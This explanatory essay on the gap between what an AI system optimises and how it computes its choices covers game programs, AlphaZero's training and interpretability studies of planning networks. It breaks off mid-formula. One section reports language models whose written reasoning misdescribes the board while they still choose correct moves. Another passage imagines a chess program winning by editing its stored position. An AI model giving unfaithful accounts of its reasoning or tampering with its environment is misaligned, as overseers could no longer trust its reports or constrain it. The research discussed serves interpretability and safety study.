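# Knowing what an AI system optimises and understanding how it does so

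## What is the difference between a system's objective and its strategy?

An AI system's objective is the result that its makers train or program it to bring about, such as checkmate in chess. Its strategy is the internal computation by which it turns a situation into an action. When people write a program by hand, they know both. When they train a neural network, they know the objective because they wrote it down, but the strategy is encoded in the network's weights, millions or billions of numbers that an automatic process adjusted. Interpretability researchers try to work out from those numbers what the network computes. Someone can be certain of a system's objective and have no idea of its strategy, and the two kinds of knowledge support different predictions.

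### Three programs for one game

Tic-tac-toe is simple enough to show the difference in full, using three programs that each play it in a different way. The table program stores a move for every position that can arise and looks up the current position to choose its move. The search program stores no moves. It tries every possible continuation to the end of the game, then picks the move that guarantees the best result. The rule program works down a short list: complete a line; block the opponent's line; make a fork, which is two threats at once; stop the opponent's fork; take the centre; take the corner opposite the opponent's; take any corner; take a side.

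The rule list needs some additions before it matches the other two programs. If X opens in a corner and O replies in another corner, X can force a win by taking a third corner, but the list would have X take the centre, which lets O draw. Once the list covers such cases and all three programs break ties between equally good moves the same way, they choose the same move in every position. They then share both an objective and a policy, the technical term for the mapping from situations to actions, whatever computes it. No number of games will distinguish them by their moves, though timing them might.

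Now add a fourth row and a fourth column, and require four marks in a line.

The table program has no entry for a board of sixteen squares. It stops, or, if a programmer feeds it only the top left nine squares, it plays without taking the other seven into account. The search program plays perfectly again once someone changes the board size and the winning line in its copy of the rules. It is slower, because players can fill nine squares in 362,880 orders and sixteen in about 21 trillion. A sensible version would therefore store its evaluations of positions, of which there are at most 43 million. If the programmer enlarges the board but forgets to change the winning line, the search program will still play flawlessly for three in a row, which is no longer the goal of the game.

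The rule program falls in between because only some of its rules carry over. "Complete a line" and "block" still work, but "take the centre" no longer applies, since the new board has four central squares instead of one. The fork rule needs a new definition because a threat now takes three marks. The program will make reasonable-looking moves, but it could lose on this board even though it never lost on the old one.

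One real version of such a program is a tic-tac-toe machine that Danny Hillis and Brian Silverman designed in 1978 out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. In a letter quoted in the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry *Original Tinkertoy Computer*, Hillis wrote that the machine had about 10,000 wooden parts and never lost. A search program on an ordinary computer had generated the tree of possible games beforehand, and the machine stored only the result. Dewdney's *A Tinkertoy computer that plays tic-tac-toe* describes this store as 48 rows of "memory spindles" that encode the critical combinations of X's and O's, which makes it a physical lookup table. Since a search can produce a lookup table, we can't tell whether a player searches just from knowing that search was used to make it.

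In an interview on Web of Stories, the computer scientist Donald Knuth recalls writing tic-tac-toe programs for a computer with room for 2,000 ten-digit numbers. One program followed a plan Knuth had worked out in advance. Another started with no knowledge of the game and kept a single digit for each position, which began at about four, rose after a win and fell after a loss. After some 120 games against the planned version, the learning version stopped losing. Two copies of the learning version settled into draws after about 350 games against each other. Knuth chose the scoring, but the digits came from the games the program played. Anyone could still read what the program had learned because each digit belonged to one position, whereas a modern network can't be read this way.

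### Four things to keep apart

Chess calls for finer words, because people use "the objective" for several different things.

The intended objective is what the designers want the system to achieve. For AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, this was roughly superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, learned from the rules alone. The specified objective is the reward or loss that the designers write down and use in training. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) scored each finished game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. In chess the two objectives are unusually close, since the rules already define winning. They would still differ if the designers had also wanted brisk or instructive play, because every win scores +1, whether it takes twenty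 moves or two hundred.

The behavioural objective is the goal that best describes what the trained system does, including in situations unlike its training. An observer has to infer it. Imagine a network whose training games all went to whichever side captured more material. "Win the game" and "win material" would fit its record equally well, and it would take a position in which the only route to checkmate runs through giving up the queen to separate them. (Goal misgeneralisation is the name for cases where a system keeps its skills in new situations and turns out to pursue the wrong one of two such goals.)

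A system's strategy is its internal computation, which can differ greatly between systems with the same objective. In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the engine that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. The objective of both programs was to win. Stockfish judged positions by features that people had crafted and weighted, and it examined about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero judged them with a neural network and examined about 80,000 a second. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

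### Marr's levels

The distinction predates deep learning. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a book on vision, Marr (1982) asks what it takes to understand a supermarket cash register and answers at three levels.

The level of computational theory covers what the device computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions, as Marr points out, define addition uniquely. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register does it: with Arabic numerals, say, adding the smallest digits first and carrying. The level of hardware covers the wires or gears. A child who adds on paper may follow the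 same algorithm as the register in very different material, and Marr gives the Tinkertoy machine as another case of a familiar algorithm in an unfamiliar substance. (An earlier version, Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), had four levels, because it separated an algorithm from the particular mechanisms that carry it out.)

Marr regarded the levels as only loosely connected and the computational theory as the most important, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying the flight of birds through feathers alone. But Marr also wrote in the chapter that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when someone pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. For example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio had devised two algorithms for stereo vision, the matching of the two eyes' images to recover depth. Both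 served the same computational theory, but experiments on what people see counted against the first as an account of the brain and in favour of the second. Behaviour can therefore be evidence about strategy, provided that someone tests the system at its limits, as on the four-by-four board.

Objective and strategy correspond fairly well to Marr's top and middle levels, but the fit is worse in one respect that matters a good deal for trained systems. In Marr's cash register example, the shopper's conditions define one operation for all numbers, including sums that no register has ever performed. Training supplies only a finite collection of situations and scores, which don't determine a single function for the situations left out.

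### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Dennett had reached a similar idea a decade earlier by thinking about prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. The player can take three approaches.

To predict a chess computer's moves from the physical stance, one works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This could succeed in principle, but Dennett calls it a "pointless and herculean labor". The physical stance is mainly useful for predicting breakdowns, which cannot be predicted from the other stances. A prediction from the design stance is based on the program's instructions and the assumption that every part works, so it fails when something malfunctions. To predict a move from the intentional stance, one attributes to the machine a goal and information about the board, then works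 out the most rational move.

The intentional stance rests on the strongest assumption, that the machine is well designed, and it can fail in more ways. The machine may have a weakness, or the observer may be wrong about its goal or about what information it has. The observer may also be too weak a player to find the best move, which is a problem when the machine is the better player. Dennett still thought the stance was the only workable method against the best chess computers of 1971, which were already too complex for their own designers to follow step by step.

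Dennett defines an intentional system pragmatically, as one whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The system need not really have any, so one can apply the definition without first settling whether its goals are real. People switch stances depending on what they want to do with the machine. An opponent takes the intentional stance, a redesigner the design stance and a repairman the physical stance. The Tinkertoy machine shows why one might need all three. A visitor playing against it does best to assume that it will make perfect moves, while an engineer adapting it to a larger board has to know that it holds a stored game tree. Neither fact helps when a line goes slack, and Hillis admitted in his letter that the machine was "flaky" and that its fishing line needed constant tightening.

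In this scheme, the design stance is hard to apply to a trained network. Dennett's redesigner could read a program whose parts had functions, such as generating candidate plans or testing their consequences. A network's makers have all of its weights, but these do not come divided into parts with functions, so anyone who wants to make a design-stance prediction first has to work out what the parts are and what they do.

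### What training fixes and what it leaves open

A strategy can arise without a designer. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Introduction*, the first chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, defines the reward as a number that the environment sends at each step. The learner's task is to make the total reward as large as possible over the long run, and the value of a situation is the total reward to expect from there on. The chapter notes that a policy, which is the learner's strategy, may be a simple lookup table or may involve extensive computation such as a search, which generalises the tic-tac-toe example.

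A loss is a number that measures how far a network's outputs lie from target outputs. After each batch of examples, gradient descent shifts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Reward is a score for what a system does, and it changes the weights through the loss.

AlphaZero joins these pieces in a loop. Its network takes in a position *s* and gives out two things. The policy head, one of two output stages, produces **p**, a probability for each possible move. The value head produces *v*, an estimate of how the game will end on the scale from −1 to +1. Around the network runs an external search, a program that people wrote by hand, which explores future positions and calls the network to evaluate them. The procedure goes like this:

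1. From the current position, the search runs many simulations; McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used 800 per move. Each simulation follows a line of play, favouring moves that the policy head rates as likely, that have led to good values so far and that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
2. The search turns the number of visits to each move into a new set of move probabilities, **π**, and the program picks its move from these.
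3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result *z*: −1, 0 or +1.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce the loss, and the improved network plays the next games.

The loss is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the value head predicted the result correctly, and the second is small when the policy head's probabilities match those the search produced. The third term discourages large weights, and *c* sets its strength.

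This formula trains the value head to predict results and the policy head to imitate the search, but it has no term that rewards winning. The program learns to win because the search prefers moves with high values, so "AlphaZero optimises winning" describes the whole loop. Anyone can read the search procedure, but the judgements that guide it are in the weights, so the complete program's strategy is likewise only partly public. The policy head can also choose moves with the search switched off, which is why McGrath and colleagues concentrated on the network as the "intuitive" side of AlphaZero's play. Somewhat like the Tinkertoy machine, the policy head has absorbed the results of a search that took place outside it. The training procedure does not reveal whether it stores the search's conclusions or has learned to do some searching of its own.

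The loss depends only on the network's outputs and the size of its weights, so training selects for performance rather than for a particular mechanism. If two settings of the weights give the same **p** and the same *v* on every training position, their losses are identical apart from the penalty on size, however differently they compute those outputs.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about AI safety on this fact, which machine learning researchers call underspecification. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well, but some of them solve the problem in different ways and so behave differently on new inputs. The paper traces these differences in behaviour to differences in internal algorithms, and concludes that good test scores are not enough evidence that a system can be trusted in new conditions. It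 argues for this position without measuring how often equally good networks behave differently, and the tic-tac-toe programs prove only that this is possible.

Training is not neutral between the candidates, either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. It compares a simple solution that fits the data slightly worse with a complex solution that fits better. After *n* examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

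(λ_complex − λ_simple) · log *n* − (loss_simple − loss_complex) · *n*

where λ measures a solution's complexity. The advantage of simplicity grows with the logarithm of *n* and the penalty for inaccuracy grows with *n* itself, so accuracy wins in the end, though possibly late. If the complexities differ by 5 and the losses by 0.01, to take invented figures, the simple solution stays ahead until about 4,000 examples. The theorem is about Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible settings of the weights by probability. Gradient descent works differently, and the paper offers the result as a guide to it and no more. If it does carry over, a network could settle for a while on a simple approximation to what its designers wanted even when they had specified the objective perfectly.

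### Ways of looking inside

Researchers cannot identify the strategy from the loss or from good play on familiar positions, so they examine the network while it runs. They look at its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Each layer in AlphaZero's main body outputs 16,384 of them. Researchers mainly use four methods to study these activations.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a specific piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether the side to move in a chess game still has both bishops. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in readable form. McGrath and colleagues, who probed AlphaZero for a wide range of chess concepts, caution that the method finds correlations and cannot show that the network uses the information.

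Activation patching tests whether a network uses a particular part of its internal state. Researchers run the network on one position, replace that part with the same part from a run on another position, and measure how much the output changes. If the preferred move switches to the one that suits the other position, the replaced part matters to the choice.

Ablation disables part of a network, usually by setting that part's activations to zero or to their average, and measures what the network does worse without it. A large drop in performance means that the network relied on the part, but a small drop is harder to interpret because other parts may have compensated.

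Steering adds a chosen direction to the network's internal state as it runs, to change its behaviour. When the behaviour changes as predicted, the direction has some causal influence on it, but adding a large enough amount can also put the network into states that no real position would produce.

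## What does knowing the objective let you predict?

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better chess than its programmers. They could not predict its next move in a difficult position, but they knew it would try to win and could be confident of a win against most opponents. In Dennett's terms, the intentional stance predicts the end of the game better than the next move. An entry on Arbital, an explanatory website to which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed, calls this state of knowledge *Vingean uncertainty*. As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of where they will lead.

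Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences). A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, and you would predict the same if your friend lived on the other side of town. Most forecasts work forward from the present step by step, but you can make this one without knowing the steps or the starting point.

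### Why the moves are out of reach

You can't predict, unaided, where Deep Blue would move in every position. If you could, you would play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted, and you don't play that well. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general version: in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence and was told by his editor that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

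The argument rules out only predicting every move. Any club player can guess that Deep Blue will recapture a queen. Knowing the objective helps here, because a queen is useful on almost any route to checkmate and a program that plays to win will rarely give one away for nothing. Even someone who played as well as Deep Blue might not predict its moves, since equally strong players often choose differently. The argument also doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, where an observer can learn perfect play and no machine can do better.

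Confidence about the result of a game against Deep Blue doesn't come from confidence about its moves. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you could write down a probability for every legal move. A second player, which Arbital calls RandomBlue, could then draw its moves at random from your probabilities. You would have the same expectations of both players at every turn, yet you should expect a much easier game against RandomBlue.

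Suppose, for illustration, that your list gives blunders a total probability of 5% on every turn. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has about an 87% chance of blundering at least once (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Deep Blue will blunder far less often, because the 5% reflects your ignorance of chess, not Deep Blue's. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than the best move you could see, so the move should lower your hopes of winning, whereas the same move from RandomBlue should raise them.

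A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later repost of Yudkowsky's essay, objected that coins have this property too, although they optimise nothing. Nobody can predict one toss, but about half of a large number of tosses will be heads. I think RandomBlue answers this objection.

You can forecast the total of a series of coin tosses from the odds on each toss, so a random imitation with the same odds would produce the same total. But the forecast that Deep Blue will win a game doesn't follow from the odds on each of its moves, and a player that chose moves at random with those odds would lose.

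### The prediction in numbers

Chess ratings put a figure on this confidence. Under the Elo system, which the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses, the gap *D* between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* offers this formula as a close approximation to its official tables:

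*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

If the gap is 800 points, the exponent is −2 and *E* is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. (The table in the federation's rating regulations, FIDE (2023), rounds this up to 1.00 for any gap above 735.) Over a hundred games the stronger player should score about 99 points. The formula doesn't distinguish 99 wins and a loss from 98 wins and two draws. It also can't be used to predict which of the 20 legal first moves White will play, because its only input is the difference between two ratings.

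Estimates of the rating gap between machines and people also involve some guesswork, because ratings are comparable only within a pool of players who face each other, and the top engines seldom play rated games against humans.

### What the prediction depends on

To get from "it plays to win" to "it will win", an observer needs four conditions to hold.

Knowing the objective helps you predict the outcome only if you have identified the objective correctly. If the friend driving you to the airport secretly wants you to miss your flight, their skill at driving makes you more likely to miss it. If someone reversed the sign of Deep Blue's evaluations, it would use the same skill to lose, and anyone who still expected it to win would be wrong about nearly every game.

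Knowing a system's objective lets you predict its behaviour only if the system is competent. A student's first chess program has the same objective as Deep Blue and loses to almost everyone. There is also a formal proof that the objective alone does not determine behaviour.

That competence must extend to the situation at hand, and a trained network can play badly in positions unlike those it learned from. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, encountered this problem in odds games, in which the engine starts without some of its pieces. They trained a specialised network for such games, and Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, while starting without a knight. In a 2025 comparison by the project, the engine still did much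 better without its queen than without both rooks, though the project thought that a network trained for the two-rook handicap might change this. Even in games without a handicap, the Go program KataGo has lost to opponents who led it into unfamiliar positions.

Finally, the rules must limit what the system can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The program can only output moves. If it also controlled the computer that stores the position, it could win by editing the position. The forecast "it will win" might still come true, but the novice would no longer know what kind of event to expect.

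### Starting a rook down

Even when all four conditions hold, the result depends on the starting position. The Elo formula does not include this because ratings come from games in which both sides begin with equal forces.

In November 2025, strong players at a club in Jerusalem played 31 games against the chess engine Leela, which started without its queenside rook. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 0.71, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, and a top engine with all its pieces should take almost every point against players of that strength.

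The time limit also affects who is likely to win, even when the engine's objective and the missing rook stay the same. In blitz games of three minutes plus two seconds a move, Leela played without that rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. At the slower speed, the project estimates that a rook is a fair handicap against a player rated about 2400, so those grandmasters should be favourites.

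With a larger handicap, fewer machines and more people can break even, though not as many people as one might think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. At the extreme, a machine with only a king cannot give checkmate, however well it plays.

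The handicap also changes the moves. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the side giving odds often has to sacrifice more pawns to create chances. An observer who knows that Leela plays to win might wrongly expect sound, solid chess.

Leela often settles for draws against weak players, which the same observer might not expect. The engine plays as though its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so if the opening goes badly it will allow a draw by repetition. In Jerusalem, weaker players tended to accept the draw while stronger ones played on, which helps explain why Leela performed better against titled players than against the field as a whole. To predict this, the observer would need to know the engine's assumption about its opponent as well as its objective.

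### Couldn't a copy predict the moves?

An obvious objection to Vinge's principle is that a second copy of Deep Blue would predict the first one's moves. A reader's comment on the Arbital entry also suggests working through the program's calculations on paper. The objection is right in principle, and the entry allows for it by saying that programmers give up the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". But doing the calculations on paper would take far too long. At Stockfish's 70 million positions a second, a person who checked one position a minute without sleeping would need 133 years to reproduce one second of search.

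Running a copy of the program on a computer is a practical way to predict its moves, provided that the copy has the same settings and searches for exactly as long. But this differs from knowing the objective, because the person running the copy needn't know whether the program is trying to win or lose. They learn each move only by having the computer repeat the search, and to forecast the result of a game they would also need a copy of the opponent. Someone who knows the objective and the players' ratings can make that forecast before the first move, without either copy.

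### Does "it optimises winning" explain anything?

The other objection is that "it wins because it optimises winning" is empty, like saying that a pill sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Yudkowsky replies in *Belief in Intelligence* by comparing Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to predict either one's next move can only guess the best move they can find, so they make the same guess for both. But if they believe that Kasparov is the better player, they expect him to beat Mr. G. That belief is not empty, because a draw or a loss would count against it.

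Predicting that a system will win because it optimises for winning is circular if its wins are the only evidence for that objective. The prediction isn't circular for Deep Blue, because its programmers wrote the objective down and its earlier games give separate evidence of its strength.

The objection is still partly right, because Deep Blue and the student's program both play to win, so the objective can't explain why only one of them succeeds. A rating measures the difference in strength but doesn't explain it. To explain it, someone has to look at how each program chooses its moves, which is also how they would look for positions where the stronger one might fail.

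### Knowing everything a Go program knows

Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, turned this gap into the challenge of knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go. The program had to be the current best, or about as good, so that understanding would have to keep pace with AI development. Someone who succeeded should be able to predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an opponent who copied its moves. They should also be able to write a new program that played the same way without copying the network's numbers.

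One reader replied that they more or less knew it already, since the best move is the one that leads to a win or gives the best chance of one. That is a fair statement of the objective, but it applies equally to every Go program.

Another proposal was a prediction test, in which the challenger would assign probabilities to the program's moves and aim for a perfect score. The test would have to ban running a second copy of the program. Vinge's principle implies that anyone who passed unaided would play Go as well as the best program, and they would also have to match its choices between equally good moves.

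Other replies doubted that a person could hold the knowledge in their head. One reader suggested that much of it might amount to a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with no reason for the weights to follow any simpler pattern. Someone also asked what it would mean to fully understand a chess endgame table, which lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left, beyond understanding the procedure that made it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered that the tables are fairly straightforward under a "lazy" version of the goal, such as building a system that can answer any question about what the program knows. Each entry makes sense by itself ("this position is a win for White"), even if nobody could keep them all in mind.

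Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, objected to the word "know". Ngo thought a trained network knows about Go in roughly the way a dog knows about running, and compared the challenge to turning an athlete's instincts into a list of propositions. Filan replied that the propositions could take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y", and guessed the work would take at least ten person-years. Filan would have accepted an inexact account of how the program responds to particular strategies, even if it didn't predict every move, so long as it captured all the relevant details.

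## Do trained game players plan ahead, and how can one tell?

Filan's challenge looks less hopeless for a smaller network and a simpler game. In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid of walls and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the mistake becomes obvious. Researchers therefore often use the game to test planning.

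Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. They built it from standard parts, without a planning procedure or a copy of the rules for trying out moves. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of the test levels. It also solved more levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move, as one would expect if it used the time to plan ahead.

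Guez and colleagues asked how to describe a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and they based their answer on its behaviour rather than its inner workings. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict results on familiar levels. But the three tic-tac-toe programs also behaved alike until the board grew, and an imitation planner could likewise fail where a real one would not.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

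*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such a network, using one of the same design with about 1.3 million weights. Its working memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the level. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and found that 59 hold parts of a plan, which they call path channels. A high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the network will push it right.

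The network builds its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values around it. It runs through its three layers three times before every move, and the plan grows during these passes:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the player, and put the first values into the path channels on nearby squares.
2. Extension kernels carry these values on to the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet. The kernels that turn corners are weaker than the ones that go straight, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it.
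3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a path from running through them.
4. The extension kernels spread negative values too. From a dead end, these travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.
6. Further channels work out how the player must move to carry out the pushes, and pass the next step to the output.

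Some path channels store only pushes that are more than about ten moves away. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later push in one of these channels until the first box has gone through.

The fourth step looks most like thinking. On one large level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative values spread back from there, the path weakened, and the other branch at the junction grew until it met the path from the box. When the researchers flipped the negative values at the wall to positive, the network's plan went straight through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to collapse next to a negative value. Flipping that value kept the neighbouring part of the plan from collapsing in 85% of cases in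 the long-term channels, but only 49% in the short-term ones, where negative values have other uses.

### How much of the network this explains

To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped what the 59 path channels remembered from one step to the next. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they wiped the other 37 channels and by 41.3% when they wiped 37 path channels picked at random, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference. They could also redirect the network's next action in 86% of cases by editing the channels for box movements.

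The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels, and they cannot say how the network decides to leave one box halfway and work on another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan wins, and they could not find out why. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels, but they all had the same architecture and played the same game.

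Even so, the account supports predictions that the objective doesn't. The network trained on 10×10 levels, and it solves zig-zag levels up to 15 squares wide but no wider. Nobody could predict that limit just from knowing that the network optimises solving levels. The limit arises because values in the channels fade as a path gets longer. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zig-zags up to 25 squares wide.

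The network usually pushes boxes along the shortest path, and the mechanism also predicts that it does so without comparing lengths. Paths grow at a fixed rate, so the shorter one normally connects first and suppresses its rival. An observer would naturally conclude that the network does compare lengths, because the reward takes off 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two explanations by planting two partly built paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network kept the long path, but it kept the short one when the long path had three squares left.

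### Finding the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already found plans in a network of this type without knowing about the channels. They defined a system as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They looked for evidence of each part.

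Researchers first trained probes to read, from the network's internal state, the direction in which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than control probes that saw only the board, so they weren't simply solving the puzzle themselves.

The evidence for evaluation is weaker because it consists largely of examples. In some levels, the decoded plan first showed an obvious route that couldn't work, then changed to a longer one. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers kept the network from moving for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes.

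To show that the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then added the probes' directions to its internal state so that it represented the short route as "never" taken and the long one as begun. When they made this change in the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials.

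A related study got much weaker results on ordinary hard levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they tried to edit those predictions, the network's action changed as intended about half the time. Their probe for the player's own steps also predicted well, but edits based on it worked only 7% of the time. The later work on channels explains part of this. The player's planned route matters only when the player isn't already pushing a box, and the probes had drawn on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

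Researchers also disagree about whether to call the network's mechanism search. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, predicting how good each one is and choosing the best. It found no stored value for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. The 2025 study found paths that compete by strength. But the planted paths showed that a path's strength doesn't measure its length, so this is at most a crude kind of evaluation.

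Planning explains why the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan changes 60% faster during the circles than at other times. The extra steps give it time to compute before a push it can't undo.

Evidence of this kind exists for chess as well as Sokoban. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes patching experiments on Leela's network in which the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network picked.

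### A plan in words, beside the wrong board

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which seems to make examining its internals unnecessary. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) checked such reasoning against the model's internals in tic-tac-toe, where every position has a known answer.

Three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, were trained by reinforcement learning to write some reasoning and then name a best move. The reward had three equal parts, for a legal move, the right format and a correct answer. Training raised the strongest model's share of best moves from 8% to 76%. It did about as well on positions it had never seen, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. In full games it never forfeited by making an illegal move, whereas the untrained version forfeited 121 of 160 games.

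Some of its written reasoning looks like planning. In one position the model had to move for O:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | X |
| X | X | |
| | O | X |

The model wrote that if O took the right-hand square of the middle row, X would have to block in the centre, and that O could therefore force a win. But X already occupied the centre, and the model also miscounted the pieces and got the rows wrong. Nagar and Tan note that the chosen move was still optimal, but so was the only other legal move. Only two squares were empty, and X would win by taking whichever one O left. In their other example, which is more telling, six squares were empty. The model wrote that only one was, but still chose an optimal move.

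Two hand-picked examples aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a correct move can follow a plan for a board that doesn't exist. Nagar and Tan conclude that the written reasoning can't be used to determine how the model chooses its moves. The reward was based on the move and the format, not on whether the reasoning was true, so it gave the model no incentive to reason accurately.

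Nagar and Tan used probes to test what information could be read from the model's internals. The probes identified whose turn it was and how far the game had got perfectly, both before and after training. They were much worse at identifying whether a position was a forced win or called for a block, scoring 0.69 before training and 0.68 after, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training therefore made the model play far better without making these strategic facts any easier to read. It did change which information dominated the middle layers, where the stage of the game became much more prominent. Nagar and Tan infer that the model learned to make better use of what the prompt already contained.

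They also used activation patching on 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one opposing piece and had different best moves. When they copied the model's internal state for one board into late layers of its run on the other, the model switched to the first board's best move in 66 pairs. Without patching, it chose that move in 10 pairs. When the copied state came from an unrelated board, the model chose that board's move in only 12. The same patch in earlier layers had no effect.

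The patching locates the decision, but a model that looked ahead and one that matched patterns could both pass the test. Nagar and Tan applied the probes at the last word of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probes would miss any planning during writing. The study is good evidence that this training didn't build up strategic concepts in advance, but weaker evidence that the model never looks ahead.

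One can sometimes tell that a model's explanations are formulaic by comparing them across positions, without examining its internals. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess-playing language model that wrongly announced checkmate on unrelated boards in almost identical words, changing only the piece and its square. If the model had misread each board, its mistakes should have varied with the boards.

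### Does the written look-ahead affect the move?

A model's written plan might be accurate and still not influence its move. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with four-in-a-row, played on a 4-by-9 board where a piece can go on any empty square. They chose this game partly because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess.

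They ran a tournament between 27 models and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read, mostly open-weight models from 2025. Another language model turned each of 9,696 pieces of reasoning into a search tree of the moves considered, the replies to each, and so on. For a sample, its trees closely matched ones a person made by hand.

The written trees were shallow, reaching 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both sides' moves, while earlier studies estimated 4 to 6 for human players. The comparison is uneven because those studies inferred people's trees from the moves they played, whereas Chen and colleagues read the models' trees from text. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves considered, looking further ahead made no measurable difference to how often the models won.

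They then asked how much the deeper parts of a tree count towards the move. Let *h*(*s*) be a quick score for a position *s*, based on features such as three pieces in a row. Their formula for the position's full value *V*(*s*), when the model is to move, is

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) · *h*(*s*) + γ · max *V*(*s*′)

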